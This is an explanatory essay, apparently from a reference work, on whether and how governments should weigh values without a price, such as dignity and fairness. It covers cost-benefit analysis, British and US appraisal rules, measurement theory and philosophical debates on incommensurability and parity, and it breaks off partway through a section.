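# Values that cannot be measured: whether and how public policy should weigh them

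## How do governments weigh the effects of a policy, and which effects get no number?

Unmeasured values are things that matter to a policy decision but have no number attached, such as dignity, fairness and the look of a landscape. They are hard to weigh because many governments compare policies by counting their effects and, where possible, pricing them. The usual method is cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a policy's benefits in money and subtracts its costs. The total leaves out any effect without a price, however much people care about it.

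To quantify an effect is to express it as a number in any unit, such as deaths avoided or species lost. To monetise it is to express it as a sum of money. Analysts can often quantify an effect without monetising it. For example, a biologist can count the birds that lose a nesting site even though nobody knows what a nest is worth in pounds.

### Cost-benefit analysis step by step

Suppose a town has a railway station with steps and no lift, where staff carry wheelchair users to the platform. The council is considering a lift that would last ten years. Its analyst begins by listing the effects. The lift would cost money to build and run. It would save time for passengers with wheelchairs, prams or heavy luggage. The building work would destroy six swifts' nests under the roof. Wheelchair users would be able to get to their train without being carried.

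The analyst then counts the 8,000 hours saved a year and the six nests lost. The last effect, on wheelchair users' dignity, has no obvious unit. The analyst could count the journeys wheelchair users make, but that would not measure their dignity.

The analyst next prices the effects. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth £10, the time saved is worth £80,000 a year. The lift costs £640,000 to build and £10,000 a year to run, but the analyst has no price for the nests.

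Some of this money arrives now and some in ten years, so the analyst discounts it, giving later sums less weight. A sum B that arrives in t years has a present value of B ÷ (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate. At a rate of 3%, the £80,000 of time saved in the first year counts as about £77,700, and the same amount in the tenth year as about £59,500.

The last step is subtraction.

| Effect | Count | Price | Present value over ten years |
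|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers' time saved | 8,000 hours a year | £10 an hour | +£682,000 |
| Building the lift | once | £640,000 | −£640,000 |
| Running the lift | every year | £10,000 a year | −£85,000 |
| Swifts' nests lost | 6 | none | outside the sum |
| Wheelchair users travel without being carried | none | none | outside the sum |
| **Net present value** | | | **−£43,000** |

The lift returns about 94p of benefit for each pound of cost, which officials call its benefit-cost ratio. On the money alone, the council should refuse. But the £43,000 shortfall is small over ten years, and a councillor who thinks the passengers' dignity is worth more than that, even after allowing for the swifts, has a reason to build. Break-even analysis formalises this reasoning by calculating how large the unpriced benefit would have to be for the policy to be worth its cost.

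### Where the prices come from

Some prices come from a market, as when the council asks a builder what a lift costs. Hours of waiting and clean air are not sold in the same way, so economists usually estimate willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get a benefit or avoid a harm.

One way to estimate what people would pay for something is to watch what they do. If two houses are alike except that one is beside a park, and that one sells for £10,000 more, the difference is evidence of what the buyer would pay to live near the park. Economists call this a revealed preference because they infer it from behaviour. The alternative is to ask people in a survey, which gives a stated preference.

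The best-known price of this kind is the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $90 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $9 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $9 million. The general rule is to divide what a person will pay by the change in that person's risk. The value can also be estimated from wages. If workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year for $900 more in annual pay, the implied value is again $9 million.

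The $9 million "value of a statistical life" is the sum of many small trades between money and slight risks, made by people who do not know which of them will die. The name misleads people, because the figure is neither what anyone would pay to save a particular person trapped in a mine nor a judgement of what that person is worth. A government that uses it to assess road barriers or air filters is trading money for safety at roughly the same rate as its citizens already do.

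Willingness to pay also depends on how much money people have. A rich household can offer more than a poor one for the same quiet street, so an analysis that adds up the offers gives more weight to the rich household's preferences. Some analysts correct for this with distributional weights, multipliers that make a pound count for more when it goes to a poorer person.

### The British Green Book

British officials follow *The Green Book* (2026), the guidance on appraisal from HM Treasury, the finance ministry. Appraisal means assessing the costs, benefits and risks of different options before the government picks one. Departments must follow the guidance for any proposal that involves significant public spending, and they should also use it to appraise regulations. Officials estimate the "social value" of each option to people living in the United Kingdom, which HM Treasury defines to include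 justice, security, health and the environment as well as economic prosperity.

The guidance sorts effects by whether officials can express them in money. Effects on wages and greenhouse gas emissions are generally monetisable, while effects on national security generally are not. HM Treasury divides the unmonetisable effects into two kinds. An effect is quantifiable if officials can give it a number but no price. HM Treasury's example is the number of species that a proposal harms. An effect is qualitative if officials cannot feasibly give it a number and can only describe it in words. At the railway station, the hours saved are monetisable, the nests are quantifiable, and the dignity of the passengers is qualitative.

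British officials are supposed to put a monetary value on an effect where possible, to quantify it in other units if they cannot, and to describe it if the evidence is too weak for either. They may also do less than this to save effort, because HM Treasury accepts that pricing every effect may be out of proportion to the decision and tells them to concentrate on the effects most likely to separate one option from another. A number may therefore be missing because, for example, there is little research or the project and its budget are small, so its absence doesn't necessarily mean that the value can't be measured.

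When a policy's main benefits have no price, officials can use cost-effectiveness analysis, which expresses only the costs in money. For example, they might compare a lift with a long ramp by the cost of each journey that a wheelchair user makes unaided. This method works well for choosing between two ways to achieve the same goal, but it cannot show whether the goal is worth the money.

After the analysis somebody has to choose, and here the 2026 edition is explicit that the sum does not decide. HM Treasury defines value for money as "the balanced judgement about the optimal use of public resources" to achieve a proposal's objectives. The judgement takes in:

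- how well the option meets its objectives (an option that fails them cannot be value for money at all);
- the monetisable costs and benefits;
- the unmonetisable costs and benefits;
- the effect on public finances;
- the distribution of costs and benefits among social groups and places, where relevant;
- risk and uncertainty.

Officials set most of these out side by side in a summary table for the minister. The definition gives no formula for combining them. It includes unmonetisable effects alongside the others, and whoever makes the judgement decides how much weight to give them.

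The wording followed a 2025 review of the manual. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* (2026) says the new edition ensures that decisions no longer rest solely on single metrics such as benefit-cost ratios. The ministry is describing its own reform, and a change in guidance is weaker evidence of this than a change in what ministers approve.

HM Treasury changed the manual again on 28 October 2026. The update log of *The Green Book* (2013), the web page that carries each new edition, lists only a change to the approach to discounting that day, so the sorting of effects and the definition of value for money appear unchanged since February. HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) explains that the 2025 review had turned up complaints about discounting, and that the ministry commissioned an independent study. According to the University of York (2026), whose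 economist Mark Freeman led the study with Ben Groom of the University of Exeter, the government then cut the headline rate from 3.5% to 3% and promised to review it every five years. Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026) reported in September that the Treasury's stated aim was a "fairer hearing" for transport, housing and social infrastructure, whose benefits take years to arrive.

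Cutting the rate from 3.5% to a flat 3% raises the present value of a £1,000 benefit in thirty years from about £356 to about £412. For the invented lift, the old rate would have widened the shortfall from £43,000 to £58,000. The cut helps distant benefits that have a price, but it does not directly help those that officials describe in words, because they have no figure to discount.

### The rules in the United States

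In the United States, cost-benefit analysis developed more around regulation than spending. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* recounts that some early supporters of the method in the Reagan administration saw it as a weapon against the regulatory state, while others came to see it as good government. Many officials under President Clinton shared the second view, though some may have seen it more as a way to inform the public.

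The central text is Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. Under this one, agencies send their most important draft rules, including those likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which is part of the president's budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). For such a rule, the agency must quantify benefits and costs "to the extent feasible". Nou and Weisbach quote this phrase in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Tax Regulations* when discussing how the process applies to tax.

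President Reagan's order of 1981 required that benefits outweigh costs. President Clinton's order required only that benefits justify costs, and a benefit can help to justify a cost without having a price. Clinton's order also tells agencies to include qualitative measures of effects that are hard to quantify but essential to consider. But it tells them to choose the approaches that "maximize net benefits", as quoted by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2018), and counts equity and distributive impacts among those benefits. The order does not explain how an agency can maximise a total when some of its parts have no number.

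President Obama went further in 2011 with Executive Order 13563. The order repeats the test that benefits must justify costs and directs agencies to quantify both as accurately as they can. Where appropriate and permitted by law, it also allows them to take account of things they can barely measure or cannot measure at all, and to discuss these in words. Its examples are fairness, human dignity, equity and the way a rule's effects fall on different groups. This is optional, so an agency can leave dignity out of its analysis without violating the order.

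OMB's Circular A-4 gives agencies detailed instructions for the analysis that Order 12866 requires. Much like the British manual, the 2003 version tells agencies to value effects in money where they can, measure them in other units where they can't, and describe them in words if neither is possible. It also warns that when agencies cannot price important effects, a figure for net benefits may mislead because it leaves those effects out.

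The legal position has changed twice in recent years. In 2023 President Biden amended the Clinton order with Executive Order 14094, and OMB replaced the 2003 circular with a longer one that, among other changes, let agencies use distributional weights. The new circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and OMB rescinded the new circular and restored the 2003 version that February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

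As of late 2026, Order 12866 is still in use. OMB's *2026 Agenda of Federal Regulations* (2026) cites it as the authority for publishing the agenda. Order 13563 also appears to stand, since the revocations of January 2025 did not include it. There is no sign of a successor to the 2003 circular, so that circular is still the working text.

Transfers can be counted exactly, but they drop out of the total. When a government takes $1 million in tax from one group and pays it to another, the loss and the gain cancel, so the payment itself has a net benefit of zero, whether the money went from rich to poor or from poor to rich. Under Circular A-4, US agencies leave transfers out of benefits and costs and discuss them separately, under distribution. HM Treasury lets British officials either enter a transfer on both sides or omit it, but they must show either way who ends up better or worse off.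 The American approach is disputed. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, relays the argument Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center made in November for exempting tax and transfer rules from the requirement altogether. When people call a policy unfair, they are often objecting to who gains and who loses, so a complete set of figures may still not measure the policy's fairness.

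Officials in both countries may present an unmeasured value to a minister or an agency head, but neither country's guidance sets how much weight it should get. Two questions remain. Should effects without a number count at all in a public decision, given how easy it is to overstate or forget them? If so, how can a government weigh them against effects that have one?

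## What does it mean to say that a value cannot be measured?

The council's analyst gave no price to the dignity of wheelchair users or to the swifts' nests. A price can be missing because nobody has done the research, because the usual way of setting prices works poorly for the effect, or because no sum of money is equivalent to it. People say "cannot be measured" in all three cases, and some also say it to make a separate claim, that nobody can rank the options. A council that lacks data can commission a study, but a study will not help if the options have no ranking.

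### Three objections to putting a price on a benefit

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, separates three objections to pricing the benefits of a regulation. The problem came up often while he headed the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs from 2009 to 2012.

Officials may lack the facts. An agency may know that a rule will reduce the number of rapes in prison but not by how many. It may know that a rule will save between 2,000 and 4,000 lives but not how likely each figure in that range is. Or it may know the number but not the price, as with the swifts' nests. Such ignorance comes in degrees. In 2010 the US government put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $23, with a range of $6 to $66, and three years later it raised the central figure to about $36. So officials understand some effects that have a price little better than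 those that don't.

An official can also have the facts and still doubt that the standard price is the right basis for a decision. Suppose a rule would let wheelchair users use public toilets without help, and each of them would pay $200 a year for that. Sunstein gives two reasons for hesitating to count the benefit as $200 a person. First, what people will pay is an imperfect guide to how much a change improves their lives, and independent access might improve wheelchair users' lives far more than the cost worsens other people's. Second, the rule may be meant to provide equal opportunity, which a government could want to promote even if the losers lost more than the winners gained. Neither reason implies that the benefit cannot be measured. A different measure, such as a survey of well-being, might work better, although Sunstein questions whether such measures are ready for official use.

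The remaining objection is that the goods are too different in kind. On this view no sum of money is the equivalent of dignity, so research cannot find the right figure, because there isn't one. Sunstein quotes John Stuart Mill's complaint that Jeremy Bentham, who reduced all value to pleasure, had overlooked honour, personal dignity and the love of beauty. Sunstein agrees with Mill that human goods are plural but denies that this rules out pricing them. People already spend particular sums on safety, leisure and their children without thinking that these are all the same sort of thing. For Sunstein, a price helps officials to make trade-offs openly and consistently, and it need not describe what the goods are. (Some people think it wrong to price such goods at all, but that is a moral objection and not a claim about measurement.)

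### What different scales allow

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation could be measured. Its 19 members debated for seven years and still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" meant. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed a way to settle the dispute. He defined measurement broadly, as giving numbers to things according to a rule, and then classified scales by the ways one can change the numbers without losing information.

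| Scale | Example | Changes that lose no information | What the numbers allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any new numbers in the same order | Ranking, and finding the middle item (the median) |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Also comparing differences and taking averages |
| Ratio | Length, or a count of objects | Multiplying by a positive constant | Also statements such as "twice as long" |

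An ordinal scale does not support addition, as an invented example shows. Planners grade views as poor, fair, good or excellent and number the grades from 1 to 4. Road plan A would leave three viewpoints graded poor, fair and excellent, for a total of 7. Plan B would leave all three fair, for a total of 6, so A scores higher. But the planners could express the same ranking with the numbers 1, 5, 6 and 7. Then A would total 13 and B would total 15, so B would score higher, although every view has the same grade as before. The totals depend on the size of the gaps between grades, and a ranking contains no information about gaps. The median view is fair under both plans whichever numbers the planners use.

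An interval scale fixes the size of the gaps between its points, but its zero is a convention. The step from 10°F to 20°F is as large as the step from 20°F to 30°F, yet 20°F is not twice as hot as 10°F. An interval scale is enough for many policy questions. As Fardell (2022) observes in *Well-Being as Need Satisfaction*, someone can add up changes in a person's well-being without knowing what zero well-being would be.

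Adding two different goods requires a rate of exchange between them, even when each can be measured. Length and mass both have ratio scales, but nobody can add three metres to two kilograms. Cost-benefit analysis gets the rate by valuing both goods in money. If there is no correct rate between dignity and travel time, the council could not calculate a total even with a perfect scale for each.

Counting an effect also does not measure its value. Losing twenty species need not be twice as bad as losing ten, since the harm depends on which species they are and what else lives there. HM Treasury's category of quantifiable effects therefore includes some whose importance nobody has measured.

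Researchers in psychology, economics and medicine still routinely average ranks despite the ban. Stevens himself conceded that doing so often led to useful results and that outlawing it would probably serve no good purpose. *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval* argues that the usual division between ordinal and interval scales is too blunt. That seems right in the planners' case. They may know that the step from poor to fair is not several times larger than the step from good to excellent, which would rule out the second set of numbers. The total would then mean something, but only because it rests on a judgement about the gaps, which the planners ought to state.

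### A ranking that no real numbers can represent

Sometimes options can be ranked completely, but not even an ordinal scale can represent the ranking. The standard example is a lexical ordering, in which one good decides first and another only breaks ties. Banerjee (2018), in *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences*, traces the example to a 1954 paper by the economist Gérard Debreu.

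Suppose a ministry ranks plans for a river by the purity of the water and uses the beauty of the banks only to break ties. Write each plan as (x, y), where x is purity and y is beauty, and let purity take any value on a continuous line. A utility function u would assign every plan a real number, with higher numbers for better plans. Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* gives economics students the following proof that no such function exists.

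1. Assume that u exists.
2. At any level of purity x, the plan (x, 2) is better than (x, 1), because the purity is equal and the banks are more beautiful. So u(x, 2) is greater than u(x, 1), and there is a gap between the two numbers.
3. Take any higher level of purity, z. The plan (z, 1) is better than (x, 2), because purity decides. So u(z, 1) is greater than u(x, 2), and the gap for z lies entirely above the gap for x. No two gaps overlap.
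4. Between any two different real numbers there is a fraction, that is, a ratio of whole numbers. Choose one fraction from each gap. Every level of purity now has a fraction of its own.
5. There are too few fractions for this. One can put all the fractions in a list, but one cannot do so with all the points on a line. Given any list of decimals, one can write a decimal that differs from the first in its first place, from the second in its second place and so on, so the list has missed it. The assumption that u exists must be false.

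The argument works only if there is a continuum of levels, which few real decisions have. If purity and beauty each have five grades, the formula 10 × purity + beauty gives every plan a number in the right order. Dean shows that any complete and consistent ranking can be numbered this way if the options can be put in a list, as every finite set can. Each option in turn gets a number that fits among those already assigned. The second good can vary continuously if the first comes in whole numbers. For example, a rule that puts deaths avoided (n) before beauty (y, zero or more) has the utility function n + y ÷ (1 + y), because the second term never reaches 1.

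The result also depends on using real numbers. *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings* (Rizza, 2015) allows infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every ordinary fraction. If ε is an infinitesimal, the function x + εy represents the river ranking exactly, because no amount of beauty multiplied by ε can outweigh the slightest difference in purity.

Despite Debreu's theorem, a minister choosing among six river plans can therefore put numbers on them, but the numbers only show an order. The formulas 10 × purity + beauty and 100 × purity + beauty rank the plans identically, so neither gives a figure that an analyst could subtract from the costs. The ministry's ranking also orders every pair of plans, including those on the continuum. A value can thus be impossible to measure with real numbers even when every option can be compared with every other.

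### Incommensurable values and incomparable options

The word "incommensurable" goes back to Greek geometry. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recounts that the Pythagoreans were scandalised to find that no ratio of whole numbers expresses the diagonal of a square in terms of its side. The two lengths can still be compared, since the diagonal is visibly longer than the side.

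Philosophers have since used "incommensurable" for at least six different ideas. Chang recommends keeping it for values that no common unit can measure, and using "incomparable" for options that cannot be ranked. On the usual account, two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Options can be comparable even when the values they involve are incommensurable. No unit measures both fairness and pleasure, but a policy that causes a grave injustice for a trivial amusement is clearly worse than one that produces neither.

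Chang also distinguishes weak incommensurability, the claim that no single unit measures all values, from strong incommensurability, the claim that no unit measures any two of them. Even the weak claim implies that cost-benefit analysis cannot accurately value everything a policy affects, if money is supposed to be the unit. Aristotle denied that money could measure all values but suggested that it might do well enough for practical purposes, which is close to Sunstein's position. Chang and Sunstein could both be right, because her point concerns accuracy and his concerns usefulness.

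One reason to believe in incommensurable values is that some losses have no substitute. Fardell describes people's commitments to a vocation, a community or a place, and argues that for many people no other good could make up for losing them. This counts against the common assumption that a person's well-being can be measured in a single unit. But the lack of a substitute doesn't show that the options are incomparable. The philosopher James Griffin warned against that inference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates his point with someone who clearly prefers vanilla ice cream but still feels that two scoops of it do not replace a scoop of chocolate. Similarly, residents may grieve for a wood that no new park can replace and still agree that the hospital built on the site was the better choice.

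"Priceless" is ambiguous too. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who is indignant at being offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz held that seeing companionship and money as incomparable is part of being capable of companionship, and he denied that companionship is simply worth more. Chang objects that people refuse to give up a friend for money but would gladly give up money for a friend if they could. If the two were incomparable, neither would rank above the other, so people seem instead to rank friendship far above money. Citizens who say that dignity has no price may likewise be ranking it far above money. In that case, an official who concludes that the two cannot be compared has misunderstood them.

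Whether two things can be compared depends on the respect in which we compare them. Two paintings may be incomparable in beauty even though one has a higher market value. Similarly, a government can determine which of two projects costs less, but it may not be able to determine which has more "social value" in HM Treasury's broad sense.

### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers usually argue that some options have no ranking with what Chang named the small-improvement argument. Raz's version compares a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. As an invented policy example, suppose the council can afford either the station lift or a meadow that a developer will otherwise build on. The councillors know what each would cost and who would benefit, and after long discussion they find neither better.

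1. The lift is neither better nor worse than the meadow.
2. The lift with a bench beside it is better than the lift alone.
3. The lift with a bench is not better than the meadow.
4. If the lift and the meadow were equally good, anything better than the lift would also be better than the meadow. The lift with a bench would then be better than the meadow, which contradicts step 3.
5. So the lift and the meadow are not equally good, and by step 1 neither is better.

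If two parcels weigh exactly the same, adding a coin to one tips the scales. But adding the bench does not change the councillors' verdict, so they did not judge the options to be exactly equal.

The argument is weakest at steps 1 and 3, where the evidence is the councillors' own sense of the matter. The meadow may be slightly better without their being able to tell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this reply and another based on language, which holds that if two things can both be called good, at least one must be as good as the other. The first reply is hard to refute, because the councillors would feel the same whether they had failed to see a ranking or there was none. But it is also hard to say what further fact about the lift or the meadow they could discover that would settle the question.

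### Incomparability, parity or vagueness

Raz accepted the argument and concluded that if neither option is better and they are not equal, they are incomparable, meaning that no ranking holds between them.

Chang accepts steps 1 to 5 but denies that the options are incomparable. In *The Possibility of Parity* she asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each was better in some respects, and neither seems to have been more creative overall. Chang thinks they are still comparable and stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par".

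Her argument proceeds in small steps. A lift that works one day a year is clearly worse than the meadow, so the two are comparable. The lift can then be improved by one working day at a time until it is the one the council has in mind. Chang holds that a small change in a single respect cannot make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. It follows that the real lift is comparable with the meadow. Since neither is better and they are not equal, they must be on a par. Critics suspect that this reasoning repeats the ancient fallacy of concluding that a man can never go bald by losing hairs, because losing one hair never seems to make him bald.

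Chang uses a mathematical proof in *Parity, interval value, and choice* to argue that giving each option a range of values cannot represent parity. An analyst who reports a benefit as "between £20,000 and £90,000" has described uncertainty about a figure, not parity.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wlodek Rabinowicz holds that one option is better than another if people are rationally required to prefer it, and that two options are on a par if people may rationally prefer either. On this account, one councillor can prefer the lift and another the meadow without either being mistaken.

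John Broome, a philosopher and economist, thinks the puzzle comes from vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the matter. If "better" has borderline cases like this, it may be neither true nor false that the lift is better than the meadow. On Raz's and Chang's readings, by contrast, the statement is false.

Broome tries to show that vagueness rules out the other readings. He considers a series of lifts ranging from useless ones, which are worse than the meadow, to superb ones, which are better. Raz and Chang believe that in a middle zone it is false that the lift is better and also false that the meadow is. The top boundary of this zone should be blurred, as the boundaries of ordinary words are. So there should be some lifts near it for which it is false that the meadow is better, but neither true nor false that the lift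 is. Broome's "collapsing principle" rules this out: if it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y. The boundary would then have to be perfectly sharp. Broome finds that not credible and concludes that the zone contains only borderline cases.

Broome's argument depends on the collapsing principle, to which several philosophers have produced counterexamples. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, also doubts the argument and builds a model that allows for both phenomena. A simpler argument for Broome's reading is that everyone already accepts that words are vague, so if vagueness explains the cases, we do not need to add a new relation. This makes vagueness the more economical explanation but does not refute the others.

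### What each reading implies for the council

The consequences depend partly on what justifies a choice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts several answers. One is that an option must be at least as good as every alternative. By that standard, the council cannot justify either the lift or the meadow if they are incomparable. Amartya Sen proposed the weaker standard that no alternative is better, which both options meet. Chang thinks the options must be ranked in some way but counts parity as a ranking, so the council may choose either if they are on a par and can justify neither if they are incomparable.

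If "better" is vague, it may also be vague which choice is justified. If a real ranking exists but the councillors do not know it, they have a reason to keep investigating, provided that the mistake they might prevent is serious enough to justify the effort.

Finer estimates are unlikely to help on any reading except ignorance. Adding a bench did not settle the choice, and neither would a slightly more accurate figure for passenger numbers. A large change could settle it, such as finding that the lift would serve ten times as many people. Break-even analysis has the same problem. The analyst can calculate that the passengers' dignity must be worth £43,000 to justify the lift's cost, but there may be a range of sums for which there is no definite answer to whether dignity is worth more.

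Being allowed to choose either option creates a problem over time. Suppose the council picks the meadow. A year later it may swap the meadow for a lift slightly worse than the one it turned down, since neither is better. The year after, it may swap that lift for a meadow slightly worse than the original. Each swap was permissible, but the town now has a worse version of what it started with. Broome replies that in choosing the meadow over a lift, the council also chose it over any inferior lift, so it cannot switch without rejecting its earlier decision. Chang holds that committing to one of two options on a par creates a new reason to stay with it. On either view, a government has a reason to be consistent that it would not have if it had tossed a coin each year.

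The choice is harder when the outcomes are uncertain. Caspar Hare devised a puzzle, adapted here to the council, in which a fair coin decides whether the town gets the lift or the meadow under each of two funding schemes. Scheme X gives the lift on heads and the meadow on tails, plus a bench either way. Scheme Y gives the meadow on heads and the lift on tails, with no bench. X looks obviously better, because it offers the same chances plus a bench. Yet on heads the council compares a lift and bench with the meadow, and on tails a meadow and bench with the lift, and X's result is not better in either case. Hare would choose X, but philosophers disagree about whether there is a reason to.

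### Which difficulty affects which value

The table below applies these distinctions to five things that often lack a price, using examples from Sunstein. The assignments are judgements, and most of the values present more than one difficulty. Incomparability has no column because it is a relation between two options. Privacy, for instance, may be easy to compare with a trivial time saving at an airport but hard to compare with a modest gain in safety.

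| Value | Example | Why it lacks a price | What research could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing health data | A rule that will save between 2,000 and 4,000 lives | The facts are missing | A better estimate, which officials could multiply by the value of a statistical life |
| Biodiversity | A rule that saves a known number of an endangered species | Officials trust no price, and the good may differ in kind from money | Counts of animals, and less certainly a price |
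| Privacy | Airport scanners that show images of passengers' bodies | Officials do not know what people would pay to avoid it, and the good may differ in kind | An estimate of what people would pay |
| Dignity | Toilets that wheelchair users can enter without help | Willingness to pay may be the wrong basis, and the good may differ in kind | What users would pay, but not whether that is the right figure |
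| Fairness | A ban on refusing health insurance to people who are already ill | Willingness to pay is the wrong basis for deciding who should gain | How many people gain and by how much, but not how much fairness should count |

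## Should a society weigh what it cannot measure?

A council could agree that carrying wheelchair users up the stairs harms their dignity and still decide about the lift on the figures alone. It might doubt that anyone can say how much dignity counts, or fear that councillors would appeal to dignity to get whatever they already wanted. The main argument against such a policy is that leaving dignity out of the decision amounts to valuing it at zero.

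### Leaving an effect out of the total

Suppose the unmeasured effects have a net worth in money, u, which nobody knows. If B is the monetised benefits and C the monetised costs, a council that cares about all the effects should build the lift if B + u is greater than C. A council that looks only at the figures builds it if B is greater than C, and so treats u as zero. The lift falls £43,000 short on the figures, so the second council refuses it, just as it would if passengers lost nothing when staff carried them upstairs. The argument doesn't need u to be a sum of money. If dignity counts in favour of the lift at all, a rule that never lets it change a decision gives it too little weight.

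Posner and Sunstein (2017) argue in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* that an American agency that ignores what people would pay to honour their moral commitments treats those commitments as worthless, and so may be acting arbitrarily, which the Administrative Procedure Act forbids. One of their cases concerns power plants that suck in fish and kill them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose lenient rules partly because the standard benefits of saving the fish, such as better recreation, were small. Critics urged it to count what everyone who cares about the fish would pay, including people who don't use the river, and said the total would justify much stricter rules. A federal appeals court had accepted a similar argument in 1989, when it struck down a formula for damage to natural areas that counted only people's use of them.

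Agencies can omit costs in the same way. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022, it gave no figure for the enjoyment smokers would lose, because economists disagree about how to measure it. In a comment on the 2023 draft of Circular A-4, the Cornell economist Kenkel said this was equivalent to assuming that everyone who chooses menthol is making a mistake. The argument from omission can therefore be used against a regulation as well as for one.

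Whether an effect gets a number also depends on data and budgets, which have little to do with its importance. Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002), in *Pricing the Priceless*, describe how the EPA assessed a limit on arsenic in drinking water. Nobody had estimated the cost of a case of non-fatal bladder cancer, and the analysts lacked the time and money to do it themselves, so they used an existing figure for chronic bronchitis. If they had refused to substitute a figure for a different disease, the cancers would have had no price in the analysis. Lenman (2000), in *Preferences in their Place*, reports that the economists who first priced environmental goods worried that goods without a price were "inadequately visible to policy makers".

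The argument from omission has two good replies. One is that an effect missing from the total can still affect the decision, because analysts may leave it for somebody else to consider later. That is true, but anyone who gives this reply concedes that somebody should weigh the effect, and the reply works only if somebody does.

The other reply is that a guess may be further from the truth than zero. If the passengers' dignity were worth £10,000, a council that ignored it would be wrong by £10,000 but still right to refuse the lift, while a council that believed a campaigner's figure of £500,000 would wrongly build it. So the argument from omission shows that zero is the wrong weight, but not that officials will choose a better one. Whether they do depends on who supplies the weight and whether anyone can check it.

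### Inflated claims and accountability

If officials may appeal to unmeasured values, they can choose the ones that support the policy they prefer. Marisam (2014), in *Virtue Analysis*, a reply to Sunstein, fears that Democratic administrations would give great weight to values that favour regulation, while Republican ones would play those down and stress others. Because the Obama order lists values such as equity and human dignity only as examples, one administration might add "magnanimity" to defend a rule that hurts a few people and helps many, and another might cite "temperance" to reject a rule about private behaviour. Marisam also notes that every agency analysis that discussed dignity had counted it as a benefit of regulating, never as a cost.

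The problem is worse when unmeasured values lie on both sides. Marisam imagines a path that would let wheelchair users reach a beautiful wilderness but make it less beautiful. Because neither access nor beauty has a figure, an administration could adjust the weight it gives each to reach the result it wanted. The agency could presume that the two cancel out, but it would then be ignoring both again. Alternatively, the White House office that reviews regulations could accept or reject claims about such values case by case until a body of practice develops. Despite these worries, Marisam favours including the values, partly because people without technical training could then follow and challenge some of an agency's reasoning.

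Officials can also be biased without being cynical. The legal scholar Daniel Farber, replying to the same article (Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*), points out that officials tend to notice evidence for what they already believe, whether they favour regulation or distrust it, and that like-minded groups make this worse. *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis* recommends counting costs and benefits to correct such errors. People often react to a vivid benefit without seeing the costs, and they judge one case without looking at others like it.

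Courts and voters have less to check when no figure exists. When an agency gives a figure, a judge can ask whether the arithmetic is right or whether a study supports the estimate. If the agency says that dignity is worth more than $50 million of costs, there is no calculation to examine. The judge can still ask how many people the rule would affect, what happens to them now and whether the agency gave dignity similar weight in its last such decision. A judge asking these questions would catch a careless claim more easily than a skilfully inflated one.

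Kenkel would leave the judgement to elected officials and the public. In an invented example, the menthol ban brings benefits of $18.9 billion a year by preventing deaths from second-hand smoke, but also leads to 5,000 violations of civil liberties as police pursue an illegal trade. If the FDA keeps the ban at the top of its ranking, it implicitly values each violation at less than $3.78 million. Kenkel argues that the agency has neither the evidence nor the expertise to do this, and should instead present the benefits in money and the violations as a count. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) also leaves the final decision to the president and political appointees, but discusses how analysts can help them make it.

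Kenkel's proposal addresses only who should weigh unmeasured values and leaves open whether a society should weigh them at all. Under it, analysts don't have to pose as moral experts. But legislatures do not vote on most regulations, so an appointee usually has to judge whether the benefits are worth the violations, and the appointee can inflate a value as easily as an economist can. The accountability objection is therefore a much stronger argument for rules about who decides and what reasons they must publish than for ignoring the values.

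### What numbers make clear and what they can hide

In *The Aims of Public Policy Address* (2013), the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told new policy students at the University of Chicago that quantification is essential because it forces people to define their terms, compare alternatives and face trade-offs. Quantification also makes a claim contestable, because opponents can see what evidence would count against it.

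These benefits are greatest when a government must decide how strict a rule should be. In *Your Money or Your Life*, a New Republic review of a book by Ackerman and Heinzerling, Sunstein considers limits on arsenic. Suppose the strictest limit costs $900 million a year and prevents at most five deaths. Saying only that life is precious doesn't explain whether to choose that limit or a looser one. The figures show that each death avoided costs at least $180 million, and people can then argue about whether to spend the money on something else. Posner and Sunstein discuss a rule that cost about $5 billion and made companies disclose minerals from war zones. They ask whether the government should have accepted a slightly more effective rule for $50 billion.

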